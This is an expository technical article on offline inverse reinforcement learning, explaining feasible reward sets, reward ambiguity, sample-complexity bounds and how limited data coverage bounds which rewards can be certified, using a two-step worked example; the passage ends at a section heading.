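# Feasible reward sets and data coverage in offline inverse reinforcement learning

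## What does it mean for a reward to fit observed behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning takes the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the form of the problem that most later work uses.

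Inferring a reward from behaviour is appealing partly because people often find it easier to show what they want than to write it down. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction from 2018, uses driving as its example. A designer writing a reward by hand would have to list every behaviour that matters and decide exactly how much more important a pedestrian is than a stop sign, whereas a driver can demonstrate the behaviour by driving. A reward might also still be useful when circumstances change, unlike a copy of someone's behaviour.

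The trouble is that many rewards explain the same behaviour, some of them absurd. Saying how many, and which, takes a few definitions.

### A decision process with the reward left out

The process runs for $H$ steps, where $H$ is called the horizon. At each step $h$ the agent is in one of finitely many states $s$ and picks one of finitely many actions $a$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p_h(s'|s,a)$; these probabilities make up the transition model. A reward function assigns a number $r_h(s,a)$ to taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. Everything except the reward function forms a decision process without a reward, which is the most that someone observing the agent's behaviour has to work with.

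A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action at every step and in every state, including states the agent never reaches. The expert is the person or policy whose behaviour was recorded. We assume that the expert's policy, $\pi^E$, is optimal for some reward that the observer cannot see.

The running example is a two-step decision process. Step 1 has a single state, $s_0$, where action $a$ always leads to state $L$ and action $b$ always leads to state $R$. At step 2 the same two actions are available in $L$ and in $R$, and the process ends after either one. The expert plays $a$ in $s_0$ and again in $L$. A policy must also specify an action for $R$, so let the expert's be $a$ there too, although nobody watching this expert will ever see it. A reward function for this process is a list of six numbers, one for each action in each of the three states.

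Two functions measure how well a policy does from a given point onwards. The Q-function $Q_h^\pi(s,a;r)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The value function $V_h^\pi(s;r)$ is the same quantity when $\pi$ picks the action at step $h$ as well. The two are tied together by the Bellman equations:

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a;r) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}^\pi(s';r), \qquad V_h^\pi(s;r) = \sum_a \pi_h(a|s)\,Q_h^\pi(s,a;r),$$

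with $V_{H+1}^\pi = 0$, since nothing comes after the last step. In the example, suppose the reward is 1 for playing $a$ in $L$ and 0 for everything else. Then the expert's value in $L$ is 1 and in $R$ it is 0, so $Q_1(s_0,a)=1$ and $Q_1(s_0,b)=0$.

The advantage of an action in a state is its Q-value minus the value of the state, at the same step and under the same reward. It measures what the agent gains or loses by switching to that action for one step and then returning to $\pi$. A policy is optimal in every state exactly when none of its advantages is positive. Checking one-step switches is enough because we can work backwards from the last step. There, a one-step switch is the only possible change, so if none helps, the policy is optimal at that step. At the step before, the policy's continuation is therefore the best one, so only the immediate choice could be improved, and the same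 argument applies to each earlier step.

One more definition matters a great deal once data enter. The visitation distribution $\rho_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. The expected return, meaning the total reward that $\pi$ can expect from the start, is then a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi;r) = \sum_{h}\sum_{s,a}\rho_h^\pi(s,a)\,r_h(s,a).$$

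The support of a policy is the set of state-action pairs it visits with positive probability. Our expert's support is $(s_0,a)$ at step 1 and $(L,a)$ at step 2. The other four of the reward's six values don't affect the expert's return, but they still matter because they help determine the return the expert would have received from other actions.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

The inverse problem is to find a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal, given that policy and the decision process without its reward. Each row in this table gives one such reward for the two-step example.

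| Reward | $(s_0,a)$ | $(s_0,b)$ | $(L,a)$ | $(L,b)$ | $(R,a)$ | $(R,b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prize in $L$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty for departing from the expert | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Prize in $L$, shifted by a potential | 3 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The zero reward fits any behaviour, because every policy earns nothing and is therefore optimal. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) points out that anyone who has seen the expert's actions can always construct at least one reward that fits, by assigning 0 to doing what the expert did and −1 to anything else. This reward solves the stated problem but contains no information beyond the record of the expert's actions.

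The fourth row is the interesting one. Attach a number $\Phi_h(s)$, a potential, to each state at each step, with $\Phi_{H+1}=0$, and change the reward to

$$r'_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \Phi_h(s) - \sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,a)\,\Phi_{h+1}(s').$$

On average, the potential of each state the agent passes through is subtracted once on the way in and added once on arrival. These terms cancel, so from any state $s$ at step $h$ the value of every policy shifts by the same amount, $\Phi_h(s)$, and comparisons between policies don't change. The last row of the table is the "prize in $L$" reward with a potential of −3 on $L$ and 0 elsewhere. In the second row the prize is in $L$, whereas in the fourth $L$ is the worst state in the process, and the agent goes there because getting there gives a reward of 3. No observation of an optimal agent in this environment could distinguish these two rewards.

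If the only aim is to reproduce the expert's behaviour here, the ambiguity is mostly harmless (the zero reward aside). It matters when someone uses the reward elsewhere. If the two corridors are swapped, so that $a$ leads to $R$ and $b$ to $L$, the best first action becomes $b$ under "prize in $L$" but is still $a$ under the third and fourth rows. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows more generally that, for a wide class of models of how behaviour depends on reward, the observed behaviour does not narrow down the reward enough to guarantee that the inferred one has the right optimal policies once the transition probabilities change.

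The same paper also considers discounting, which multiplies rewards at each later step by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. It shows that if the model of behaviour cannot distinguish rewards that differ by a potential, no guarantee holds after even a small change in $\gamma$. For example, take "prize in $L$" and put a potential of 1,000 on $L$, so that the first step towards $L$ has a reward of −1,000 and playing $a$ there has a reward of 1,001. Undiscounted, the expert's route is still worth 1 and the alternative 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route is worth $-1000 + 0.99 \times 1001$, about −9, and the alternative is still worth 0. Under the original reward, $a$ would have remained the better choice. Capping the size of rewards limits this problem but does not help with the swapped corridors.

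### Ng and Russell's characterisation, and the habit of picking one

Ng and Russell knew about the ambiguity and began by describing it. They worked with processes that run forever, a discount factor $\gamma$, and rewards $R(s)$ that depend on the state alone. Relabel the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is called $a_1$, and let $P_a$ be the matrix whose row for state $s$ lists the probabilities of each next state after action $a$. Then the expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

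$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0,$$

where $\succeq 0$ means that every entry is non-negative.

Songhwai Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* prove the condition in a few lines. Since $R(s)$ does not depend on the action, the best action is the one that leads to better next states on average, which means $P_{a_1}V \succeq P_aV$. The expert's value function satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$, so $V = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$. Substituting this into the inequality gives the condition, which is a set of linear inequalities in $R$, one per state and alternative action. Any constant reward, including zero, satisfies them, because each row of $P_{a_1}$ and of $P_a$ sums to one and constants cancel in the difference.

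In the two-step example, restricting the reward to states reduces the conditions for fitting the behaviour to a single inequality, that $L$ be worth at least as much as $R$. This simplification comes from the restriction rather than the behaviour, because a state-only reward rules out in advance an expert who simply likes playing $a$.

After describing the whole set, Ng and Russell chose one reward from it. Because the constraints are linear, a linear programme can find the reward that satisfies them and scores best on a further criterion. Their first criterion maximises the margin by which the expert's action beats the next best, with a bound on the size of the reward so that the margin cannot grow without limit. Their second favours small rewards, with a penalty that pushes the rewards of most states towards zero. Both are reasonable preferences, but they are not evidence about the expert.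 Later authors added other criteria, including maximum entropy (roughly, assuming nothing beyond what the demonstrations require) and matching the expert's average features.

### From one reward to the whole set

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, returned to studying the whole set of rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. They wanted to know how errors from having too few observations of the expert or the environment affect the inferred reward. For a single reward, the answer depends on the criterion used to select it, so each algorithm would need its own theory. Existing theory had mostly avoided this by assuming that only one reward fits, a strong assumption for a problem best known for having many. Metelli and colleagues treat an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm as a rule for choosing a member of the set, so they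 can ask how well the data determine the set before any choice is made. The true reward is guaranteed to be in the set, but no selection criterion guarantees that it will be the one chosen.

Their feasible reward set contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal, and optimal here means in every state. Spelled out, an action that the expert plays must have an advantage of exactly zero, and an action that the expert does not play must have an advantage of zero or less. If the second condition holds strictly, with a real loss for every unplayed action, the expert's policy is the only optimal one. They also turned these conditions into a formula that generates the members of the set, which later authors developed under the name of reward mapping. For a process with $H$ steps and an expert who never randomises, Lazzati and colleagues write the same set as

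$$\left\{ r : Q_h^{\pi^E}(s,\pi_h^E(s);r) \ge Q_h^{\pi^E}(s,a;r)\ \text{ for every state } s,\ \text{action } a \text{ and step } h \right\}.$$

In the two-step example this comes to three inequalities:

$$r_2(L,a) \ge r_2(L,b),$$
$$r_2(R,a) \ge r_2(R,b),$$
$$r_1(s_0,a) + r_2(L,a) \ \ge\ r_1(s_0,b) + r_2(R,a).$$

The first and second inequalities require $a$ to be the better action in $L$ and in $R$, respectively. The third requires the expert's return from going to $L$ to be at least the return from going to $R$ and playing $a$ there. The rewards in all four rows of the table satisfy these inequalities. A reward of 1 for playing $b$ in $R$ and 0 elsewhere violates the second inequality.

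That second inequality is a strange requirement because it concerns a choice in a state that the expert never enters. Lazzati and colleagues later dropped it and required only that the expert's policy earn the highest possible return from the start. This change matters a good deal when the data are fixed in advance.

Because all the conditions are linear and have zero on one side, multiplying any reward in the set by a positive number gives another reward in the set. The error in an estimate of the set is therefore meaningful only if the scale of the rewards is fixed. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep every reward between −1 and 1. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to one.

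Working with the set only postpones the ambiguity, because training an agent still requires choosing one reward from it. Kim and colleagues note that their set includes the constant reward, which cannot separate the observed behaviour from bad behaviour, and that a solver may well return it, depending on how it breaks ties. Metelli and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice matters by comparing four ways of picking a reward from the estimated set on 200 randomly generated decision processes. The three that used a sensible criterion approached the right behaviour faster as data accumulated than the one that picked at random. The random pick also improved, but its error did not easily get near zero, probably because it tended to select rewards that hardly distinguish one policy from another.

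They also tested whether a reward chosen this way is useful in a changed environment. They used a three-by-three grid with an obstacle in the middle cell that bounced the agent back with some probability. The best route goes through the middle cell if the obstacle never blocks and around it if it always does. The expert acted in a grid where the obstacle blocked 80% of the time. Copying the expert's actions worked when the new grid was the same but got worse as the blocking probability fell, while the inferred reward led to the optimal policy. This is encouraging, but the rewards in these experiments depended only on the state, and the theory behind the method assumes that every reward that fits in the original environment also fits how the expert would behave in the new one. The swapped corridors violate that assumption, and it is hard to see how an observer with data from one environment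 could check it.

### When every action can be tried

The clearest results on how much data is needed to estimate the set assume a simulator, or generative model. The learner can query any state, action and step any number of times, and each query returns a sampled next state and the action the expert would take in the queried state. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) identifies the 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues as the first analysis of this kind. The 2021 bound has two parts, one for errors about which actions the expert takes and one for errors about where actions lead. If the expert never randomises, one query per state is enough to eliminate the first kind of error. Reducing the second takes repeated sampling and accounts for most of the samples needed.

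The 2021 guarantee concerned one target reward in the true set and one in the estimated set at a time. The 2023 paper by Metelli and colleagues asks for more. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every reward in the true set must have a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most $\epsilon$ in any entry, and the other way round. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, they prove that whatever algorithm the learner uses, there is some problem on which it needs, on average, at least

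$$\frac{1}{1024}\,\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac12\log\frac1\delta + \frac15 S\right)$$

samples, provided that $\delta \le 1/32$, $S \ge 9$, $A \ge 2$ and $H \ge 12$. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, $H^3$ becomes $H^2$ and the constant in front doubles to 1/512.

The proof uses two kinds of hard problem. In the first, the expert always plays one action, and every action leads to one of two final states with equal probability, except for a single unknown action that reaches the first state slightly more often. A correct reward set has to make the expert's action at least as good as that one, so the learner must find it among the $A$ candidates. In the second, each action that the expert does not play raises or lowers the probabilities of roughly $S$ next states in its own pattern, and the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with $S$. The extra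 factor of $S$ arises because the learner has to recover the pattern, since the guarantee covers every reward in the set, including those most affected by the learner's errors.

Both constructions take the expert's policy as known. All the effort goes into learning which states follow from the actions the expert did not choose.

A simple algorithm matches this bound's dependence on $H$, $S$, $A$, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ up to logarithmic factors. It draws one sample from every combination of state, action and step, updates its estimates of the transition probabilities, and repeats until the worst-estimated combination is accurate enough. These results establish how the sample requirement scales, but not how many samples a given problem needs. For 10 states, 4 actions, 12 steps, an error of 0.1 and 99% confidence, the lower bound is about 29,000 samples and the upper bound is about 7 billion.

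Restricting the rewards, as Ng and Russell did, shrinks the feasible set but can make it more sensitive to estimation error. Without restrictions, a small error in the estimated transition probabilities causes only a small error in the set. This is no longer true when rewards can depend only on the state. In the 2023 paper, Metelli and colleagues build a case where the expert's action leads to one state slightly more than half the time in truth but slightly less than half the time in the estimate. This reverses the ordering of the two states' rewards, and the true and estimated sets end up at least 1 apart on a scale from −1 to 1, however small the original error. Requiring the same reward at every step, or a minimum margin between the expert's action and the others, causes similar failures.

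With a simulator, the learner in the two-step example can try $b$ in $s_0$ a few times, see that it leads to $R$, and ask what the expert would do there. Recordings of the expert's own runs always show $a$ in $s_0$ followed by $a$ in $L$, so they don't show where $b$ leads, however many runs there are.

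## Which facts about a reward can a fixed dataset settle?

The expert's recordings in the two-step example also don't show what the expert would do in $R$, but a slightly weaker definition of fit doesn't require knowing this. Not knowing where $b$ leads is a real problem, and missing information about where actions lead accounts for most of what a fixed dataset can't establish.

Lazzati and colleagues analyse both gaps for an expert who never randomises. Their observer uses a dataset from the expert to learn which actions the expert chooses. A second dataset, from a behaviour policy that may try other actions, shows where actions lead. The behaviour policy can be the expert's own, in which case there is only one dataset. Lazzati and colleagues assume, mostly for convenience, that the behaviour policy sometimes plays the expert's action in every state the expert reaches. An observer could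 pool the two datasets instead.

### A weaker definition of fit

Instead of optimality in every state, Lazzati and colleagues ask only that no policy have a higher expected return than the expert's from the start of the process:

$$\mathcal{R}_{p,\pi^E} = \{\, r : J(\pi^E;p,r) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi;p,r) \,\}.$$

The subscript $p$ is there because the set depends on the transition model.

In the example, the expert earns $r_1(s_0,a) + r_2(L,a)$. An agent could do something else by going to $L$ and playing $b$, or by going to $R$ and playing whichever action pays more there. Write $m$ for the larger of $r_2(R,a)$ and $r_2(R,b)$. A reward fits exactly when

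$$r_2(L,a) \ge r_2(L,b),$$
$$r_1(s_0,a) + r_2(L,a) \ \ge\ r_1(s_0,b) + m.$$

The requirement that $a$ beat $b$ in $R$ no longer applies, but $R$ still matters because the second inequality now uses the best action in $R$ instead of the expert's.

Suppose a reward gives 1 for $a$ in $L$, 0.5 for $b$ in $R$ and 0 otherwise. It fits in the new sense because the expert receives 1 and could have received at most 0.5 by going to $R$. It doesn't fit in the old sense, because an agent starting in $R$ would do better with $b$ than with the expert's $a$. If the reward gave 2 for $b$ in $R$ instead, it would fit in neither sense, because the expert would do better by going to $R$.

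Their Theorem 3.1 extends this to any finite process. Consider all the policies $\overline{\pi}$ that act as the expert does in every state the expert reaches, and act in any way at all elsewhere. A reward is in the new set if and only if, for every such $\overline{\pi}$, every state $s$ that the expert reaches at step $h$, and every action $a$,

$$Q_h^{\overline{\pi}}(s,\pi_h^E(s);p,r) \ \ge\ Q_h^{\overline{\pi}}(s,a;p,r).$$

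The comparison has to hold for every $\overline{\pi}$, because a badly chosen one could make leaving the expert's path look worse than it is. For example, if the reward for $b$ in $R$ is 2, a policy that plays $a$ in $R$ gets nothing there, so going to $R$ looks like a mistake, but it isn't one if the policy plays $b$ there.

To see why the theorem holds, first take a reward that passes the test. Among the policies $\overline{\pi}$, pick one that, in each state the expert never reaches, plays the best action given what it will do later. No one-step switch improves this policy in those states, by construction, or in the expert's states, because the reward passes the test. The policy is therefore optimal in every state. Its return from the start equals the expert's, so the expert's return is the highest possible.

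For the other direction, Lazzati and colleagues use the performance difference lemma. If $\pi^*$ is optimal in every state, the expert's return minus that of $\pi^*$ equals the sum of the advantages of the expert's actions under $\pi^*$, weighted by how often the expert visits each state-action pair. None of those advantages is positive, so an expert with the highest possible return must have an advantage of zero at every pair it visits. The expert's action is therefore at least as good as any other action followed by optimal play, and so at least as good as any other action followed by $\overline{\pi}$.

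The new set is also the union of the old sets for all policies that match the expert in the states the expert visits. An observer using the new definition therefore doesn't need to know how the expert would act in other states, and accepts any reward that is compatible with at least one way the expert might act there.

The drawback is that a reward in the new set but not the old one may lead an agent to act differently from the expert in states the expert avoids. An agent that earns the highest return never reaches those states as long as it starts where the expert did and the environment stays the same. If the environment changes and carries the agent to $R$, the inferred reward may lead it to play $b$ where the expert would have played $a$. The original definition would rule out such rewards, but applying it requires knowing what the expert does in $R$, which the recordings don't show.

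### Two environments, one dataset

Under the new definition, the observer needs to know the expert's action in the states the expert reaches, which the dataset shows. The observer also needs to know where actions lead, including actions that don't appear in the dataset. A larger dataset from the same behaviour policy won't show where those missing actions lead.

Imagine two versions of the two-step example that differ only in what $b$ does from $s_0$. In one version, the true one, $b$ leads to $R$. In the other it leads to $L$, just as $a$ does. If the behaviour policy never plays $b$ in $s_0$, every possible recording has the same probability in both versions. The feasible reward sets are different, though. Both require $r_2(L,a) \ge r_2(L,b)$. The true version adds

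$$r_1(s_0,a) + r_2(L,a) \ge r_1(s_0,b) + m,$$

whereas in the other version the agent ends up in $L$ either way, so the value of $L$ cancels and what remains is

$$r_1(s_0,a) \ge r_1(s_0,b).$$

Lazzati and colleagues use this to prove an impossibility result. They call a quantity learnable if some algorithm can estimate it to any accuracy, with any probability short of certainty, from a finite number of samples. If an algorithm could do this for the feasible reward set, it could achieve an error below $c/2$ with probability above one half, where $c$ is the distance between the sets for the two versions. Its output would then be within $c/2$ of the first set more than half the time in the first version, and within $c/2$ of the second set more than half the time in the second. But the data have the same distribution in both versions, so the output does too. No output can be within $c/2$ of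 both sets, so these two events can't both have probability above one half, and no such algorithm exists.

The argument holds for any measure of distance between sets that meets some mild conditions, and it applies to both the old set and the new one. Even when Lazzati and colleagues give the learner the expert's complete policy, including in unvisited states, the estimate fails.

Under the old definition, any uncovered state-action pair causes the failure. Under the new one, the feasible set remains learnable if the uncovered pairs all belong to states that no policy can reach, because their rewards don't affect whether the expert's return is the highest. For example, if the process never starts in a certain state, the dataset doesn't need to cover starting there. Lazzati and colleagues state that the failure occurs when the behaviour policy never enters some reachable state, such as $R$.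 An untried action in a reachable state can also cause it, even if the behaviour policy enters every reachable state. This would be the case if $b$ led to $L$, because the observer wouldn't know that no reachable state had been missed.

### Bounds that hold in every possible environment

Lazzati and colleagues therefore stop trying to learn the feasible set itself and look for sets on either side of it. Let $[p]$ be the collection of all transition models that agree with the true one on the behaviour policy's support. These are the environments that the data can never rule out. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that fit in all of them, and the super-feasible set contains the rewards that fit in at least one:

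$$\mathcal{R}^{\cap} = \bigcap_{p' \in [p]} \mathcal{R}_{p',\pi^E}, \qquad \mathcal{R}^{\cup} = \bigcup_{p' \in [p]} \mathcal{R}_{p',\pi^E}.$$

The true environment belongs to $[p]$, so the feasible set contains the sub-feasible set and lies inside the super-feasible set. An observer can certify any reward in the sub-feasible set, since it is feasible whatever the untried actions do, and can rule out any reward outside the super-feasible set, since it is feasible under no model in $[p]$. The rewards in between stay undecided, even with unlimited data from the same behaviour policy. If that policy covers every state-action pair, $[p]$ contains only the true model and the three sets coincide.

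Lazzati and colleagues give an algorithm that learns both bounds (described in a later section) and prove that no learnable bounds are tighter. Suppose a learnable set always lies inside the feasible set and is larger than the sub-feasible set. It then contains a reward that the sub-feasible set leaves out, so that reward doesn't fit in some environment in $[p]$. The data look the same in that environment, so a procedure that learns the set still accepts the reward, wrongly. Similarly, any learnable outer bound smaller than the super-feasible set leaves out a reward that fits in some environment the data allow.

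"Tightest" here means tightest for an observer who knows the states and actions but has no evidence about transitions beyond the recordings. Real observers often know more. If a floor plan shows that the two corridors lead to different rooms, then $b$ must lead to $R$, and the gap between the bounds closes without anyone trying $b$. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but the extra knowledge has to come from outside the dataset, and the conclusions depend on its accuracy.

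The collection $[p]$ usually contains infinitely many environments, but checking one is enough for each bound. The behaviour policy covers everything the expert does, so the expert's return is the same in every environment in $[p]$, and only the returns from leaving the expert's path vary. To test whether a reward is in the sub-feasible set, we work backwards from the last step and assume that every uncovered action leads to the next state with the highest value. This gives every departure from the expert's path the highest return consistent with the data. If the expert's actions are still optimal, they are optimal in every environment in $[p]$. To test for the super-feasible set, we instead assume that uncovered actions lead to the next state with the lowest value.

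The weaker definition of fit makes a large difference here, because under the original one the observer has to allow for every environment in $[p]$ and also for everything the expert might do in unvisited states. Lazzati and colleagues show that if the behaviour policy misses at least one state at every step, a reward can be certified only if it meets strict conditions after the first step. The expert's action must have the same reward in every state the expert reaches, and other actions in those states must have that reward or less. In the states that the behaviour policy misses, every action must have exactly that reward.

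The expert might do anything in an unvisited state, so every action there has to be optimal under the reward. Those actions might also lead anywhere, so every state at the next step has to have the same value. A reward that meets these conditions can penalise departures from the expert's actions, but it can't make one later state more valuable than another.

### Four rewards

In the two-step example with $b$ never tried in $s_0$, the observer is missing one number, the probability that $b$ leads to $R$. (Nobody has tried $b$ in $L$ either, but the process ends after it, so there is nothing to find out.) A reward with $r_2(L,a) \ge r_2(L,b)$ is in the sub-feasible set if

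$$r_1(s_0,a) + r_2(L,a) \ \ge\ r_1(s_0,b) + \max\{r_2(L,a),\, m\},$$

and in the super-feasible set if the same inequality holds with a minimum in place of the maximum.

The table lists four rewards in the form $[r_1(s_0,a),\ r_1(s_0,b),\ r_2(L,a),\ r_2(L,b),\ m]$, where $m$ is still the best reward available in $R$. For each reward, it gives the expert's return and the best return after playing $b$ first, for each state that $b$ might lead to.

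| Reward | Expert's return | $b$ first, if it leads to $R$ (true) | $b$ first, if it leads to $L$ | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = [0, −1, 0, −1, 0] | 0 | −1 | −1 | Certainly feasible |
| B = [0, 0.5, 1, 0, 0] | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Feasible, but nobody can certify it |
| C = [0, 2, 1, 0, 0] | 1 | 2 | 3 | Certainly infeasible |
| D = [0, −0.5, 1, 0, 2] | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Infeasible, but nobody can exclude it |

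Reward A is the penalty from the earlier table for departing from the expert. It fits in every environment because the expert collects 0 and no other behaviour can collect more. A reward like this always exists, so the sub-feasible set is never empty. Reward C fails in every environment because it gives 2 immediately for $b$, which is more than the expert's total return, and neither $L$ nor $R$ has a negative value to offset this.

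B and D are undecided for opposite reasons. Under B, $b$ gives some immediate reward, but the expert forgoes it to reach $L$, which is worth more than $R$. Under D, $R$ is the best state in the process, and the expert avoids $b$ because it carries a penalty and leads only to $L$. The recordings fit both accounts, even though they nearly contradict each other about how the expert values $R$.

If $b$ leads to $R$ with probability $q$ and to $L$ otherwise, the return after playing $b$ is $0.5 + (1-q)$ under B and $-0.5 + 2q + (1-q)$ under D. The expert's return is 1 under both. So B fits when $q$ is at least one half, and D fits when $q$ is at most one half. At least one of them fits for any $q$, but the observer can't tell which.

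Once the observer knows that $b$ leads to $R$, the fourth column of the table no longer applies. B becomes certain, because 0.5 is less than 1, and D becomes impossible, because 1.5 is more than 1. The observer can settle both without knowing what the expert would do in $R$. Settling B also doesn't require an exact value of $q$, only confidence that it is at least one half, which a modest number of trials of $b$ could provide.

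Algorithms that return a single reward must choose it from this undecided region, whether or not they keep track of the region. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), which proposes one such algorithm, notes that existing methods often overestimate the rewards of actions missing from the data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a conservatism penalty used with maximum-likelihood methods, which look for the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. The penalty stops these methods from assigning extreme values to anything outside the data's support while they work out how an agent would act under a candidate reward.

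The lecture note describes the penalty as useful, and for planning it probably is. When inferring rewards, though, it makes rewards like D easier to accept, because a low value for $b$ amounts to a guess that $b$ leads to nothing good, and the expert's refusal to play it then needs little explanation. A cautious planner should assume the worst about an untried action, but someone trying to certify a reward should assume the best, because the reward has to explain why the expert turned the action down.

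### Inequalities, not values

A dataset does not necessarily determine the reward on the state-action pairs it covers, and it can constrain the reward on pairs it does not cover.

The recordings don't rule out any values for the rewards of the two pairs the expert visits, $(s_0,a)$ and $(L,a)$. Suppose these rewards are any two numbers $x$ and $y$, with $r_1(s_0,b)$ no higher than $x$, and $r_2(L,b)$ and $m$ no higher than $y$. Wherever $b$ leads, the best return after playing it first is then at most $x+y$, which is what the expert earns, so the reward is in the sub-feasible set. The recordings therefore don't even determine whether the expert's total is positive or negative. The same construction works in larger processes if the rewards off the expert's path are low enough.

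*Reward Compatibility* notes that even exact knowledge of the expert's policy does not single out the true reward. Full coverage of the environment doesn't either, because adding a potential still changes the values on the visited pairs.

The second half of the summary is wrong because the data also constrain the reward on pairs that nobody visited. The observer can exclude C because of the reward C assigns to $b$ in $s_0$, an action that never appears in the recordings.

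The data determine a set of inequalities, each linking several entries of the reward. Some compare only immediate rewards, such as $r_2(L,a) \ge r_2(L,b)$ at the last step, but most compare one route with another. Covering another state-action pair makes these comparisons more precise, because the observer no longer has to allow for every state the action might lead to, but it does not determine the pair's reward.

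### When the expert is the only source of data

In the most common setting for inverse reinforcement learning, the only recordings are the expert's own. The behaviour policy is then the expert's policy, and the observer has no information about where any declined action leads. Lazzati and colleagues call their result for this case a "bitter lesson". Their Proposition 8.1 states that if a reward $r$ is in the sub-feasible set, then in every state $s$ that the expert reaches at step $h$, and for every action $a$,

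$$r_h(s,\pi_h^E(s)) \ \ge\ r_h(s,a).$$

An observer with expert data alone can never certify a reward that pays more at once for something the expert declined to do.

The proof is short. Let $a^E$ be the expert's action in $s$ and let $a$ be another action. A reward in the sub-feasible set fits in every environment $p'$ that agrees with the recordings, so in each of them $a^E$ is at least as good as $a$ when optimal play follows. Writing $V^*_{h+1}(s')$ for the value of state $s'$ under optimal play in $p'$, this means

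$$r_h(s,a) \ \le\ r_h(s,a^E) + \sum_{s'} p_h(s'|s,a^E)\,V^*_{h+1}(s') - \sum_{s'} p'_h(s'|s,a)\,V^*_{h+1}(s').$$

Nobody played $a$ in this state, so the inequality has to hold for every possible $p'_h(\cdot|s,a)$, including the one that leads with certainty to the most valuable next state. This choice affects only step $h$, so the values from step $h+1$ onwards stay the same. The last sum is then the largest of these values, and the sum before it is an average of them, so subtracting the last sum from the one before it gives zero or less. Therefore $r_h(s,a) \le r_h(s,a^E)$.

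B breaks this rule because it assigns a reward of 0.5 to $b$ and 0 to $a$. Under B, the expert gives up immediate reward for a larger reward later, which is ordinary behavior. To certify B from the expert's recordings, the observer would have to be sure that $b$ doesn't also lead to that larger reward. The rule is necessary but not sufficient, since D obeys it by assigning less reward to $b$ than to $a$ but isn't feasible.

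Lazzati and colleagues conclude that, with expert data alone, inverse reinforcement learning becomes more like behavioural cloning and shares its limitations. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's actions without inferring their purpose.

The restriction may seem cosmetic, because any feasible reward can be rewritten, using a potential, so that it obeys the rule. Using minus the value of each state as the potential turns B into [0, −0.5, 0, −1, 0], which are the advantages under B. In the true environment this reward ranks policies exactly as B does, and it is in the sub-feasible set because it is 0 along the expert's route and at most 0 elsewhere.

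The rewritten reward is useful only where B itself isn't needed, because it has the layout of the original environment built into it. Calculating it also requires knowing where $b$ leads, which is the missing fact. If the two corridors are swapped again, the best first action is $b$ under B but still $a$ under the rewritten reward. An observer with only the expert's recordings can certify the rewritten reward, which reproduces the expert's behaviour, but not B, which is needed to choose the best action when the environment changes.

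The restriction disappears if the observer learns where some declined action $a$ leads from $s$ and its next-state distribution differs from that of the expert's action. By Proposition 8.2, the sub-feasible set then contains a reward with $r_h(s,a) > r_h(s,a^E)$. This requires a step after $h$, because where an action leads makes no difference at the last step.

Because the two sets of probabilities differ, such a reward can be built around a next state that is more likely after $a^E$ than after $a$, by a margin $d$. The reward is 1 for the expert's action in that state at step $h+1$, $d$ for playing $a$ in $s$ at step $h$, −2 for every other declined action in a state that the expert reaches, and 0 for everything else. In $s$, playing $a$ adds $d$ immediately and lowers the chance of getting the later reward of 1 by $d$, so $a$ and $a^E$ are equally good. Any other departure from the expert's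 path loses 2 immediately and can gain back at most 2 afterward. The reward is therefore feasible in every environment that the data still allow, even though it is higher for $a$ than for $a^E$.

In the two-step example, knowing that $b$ leads to $R$ lets the observer certify rewards that give $b$ more than $a$ by up to $r_2(L,a) - m$, the amount by which $L$ is worth more than $R$. For B this amount is 1, and B gives $b$ 0.5 more than $a$. In a longer process with many actions, however, learning about one declined action doesn't help with the others. To certify a reward, the observer needs evidence about every action that has a higher immediate reward than the expert's own in any state along the expert's route. This evidence could come from a behaviour policy that explores more or, as a later section explains, from an expert who sometimes picks other actions.

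## When is an estimated reward close enough to plan with?

With finitely many recordings, estimates of the transition probabilities are slightly wrong even for the state-action pairs the data cover, and so is any reward calculated from them. Whether that reward is accurate enough to train an agent on depends on the size of the error, where it occurs, and whether it makes the reward too high or too low.

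Suppose the expert's true reward is reward A from the two-step example, which gives −1 for every departure from the expert's actions. An estimate matches it everywhere except for $b$ in $s_0$, where it gives 2 instead of −1. The estimate is exact for every action the expert takes, but an agent planning with it plays $b$, expecting a return of 2. Under the true reward, the agent gets −1 and the expert gets 0.

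### Measuring the error in one reward

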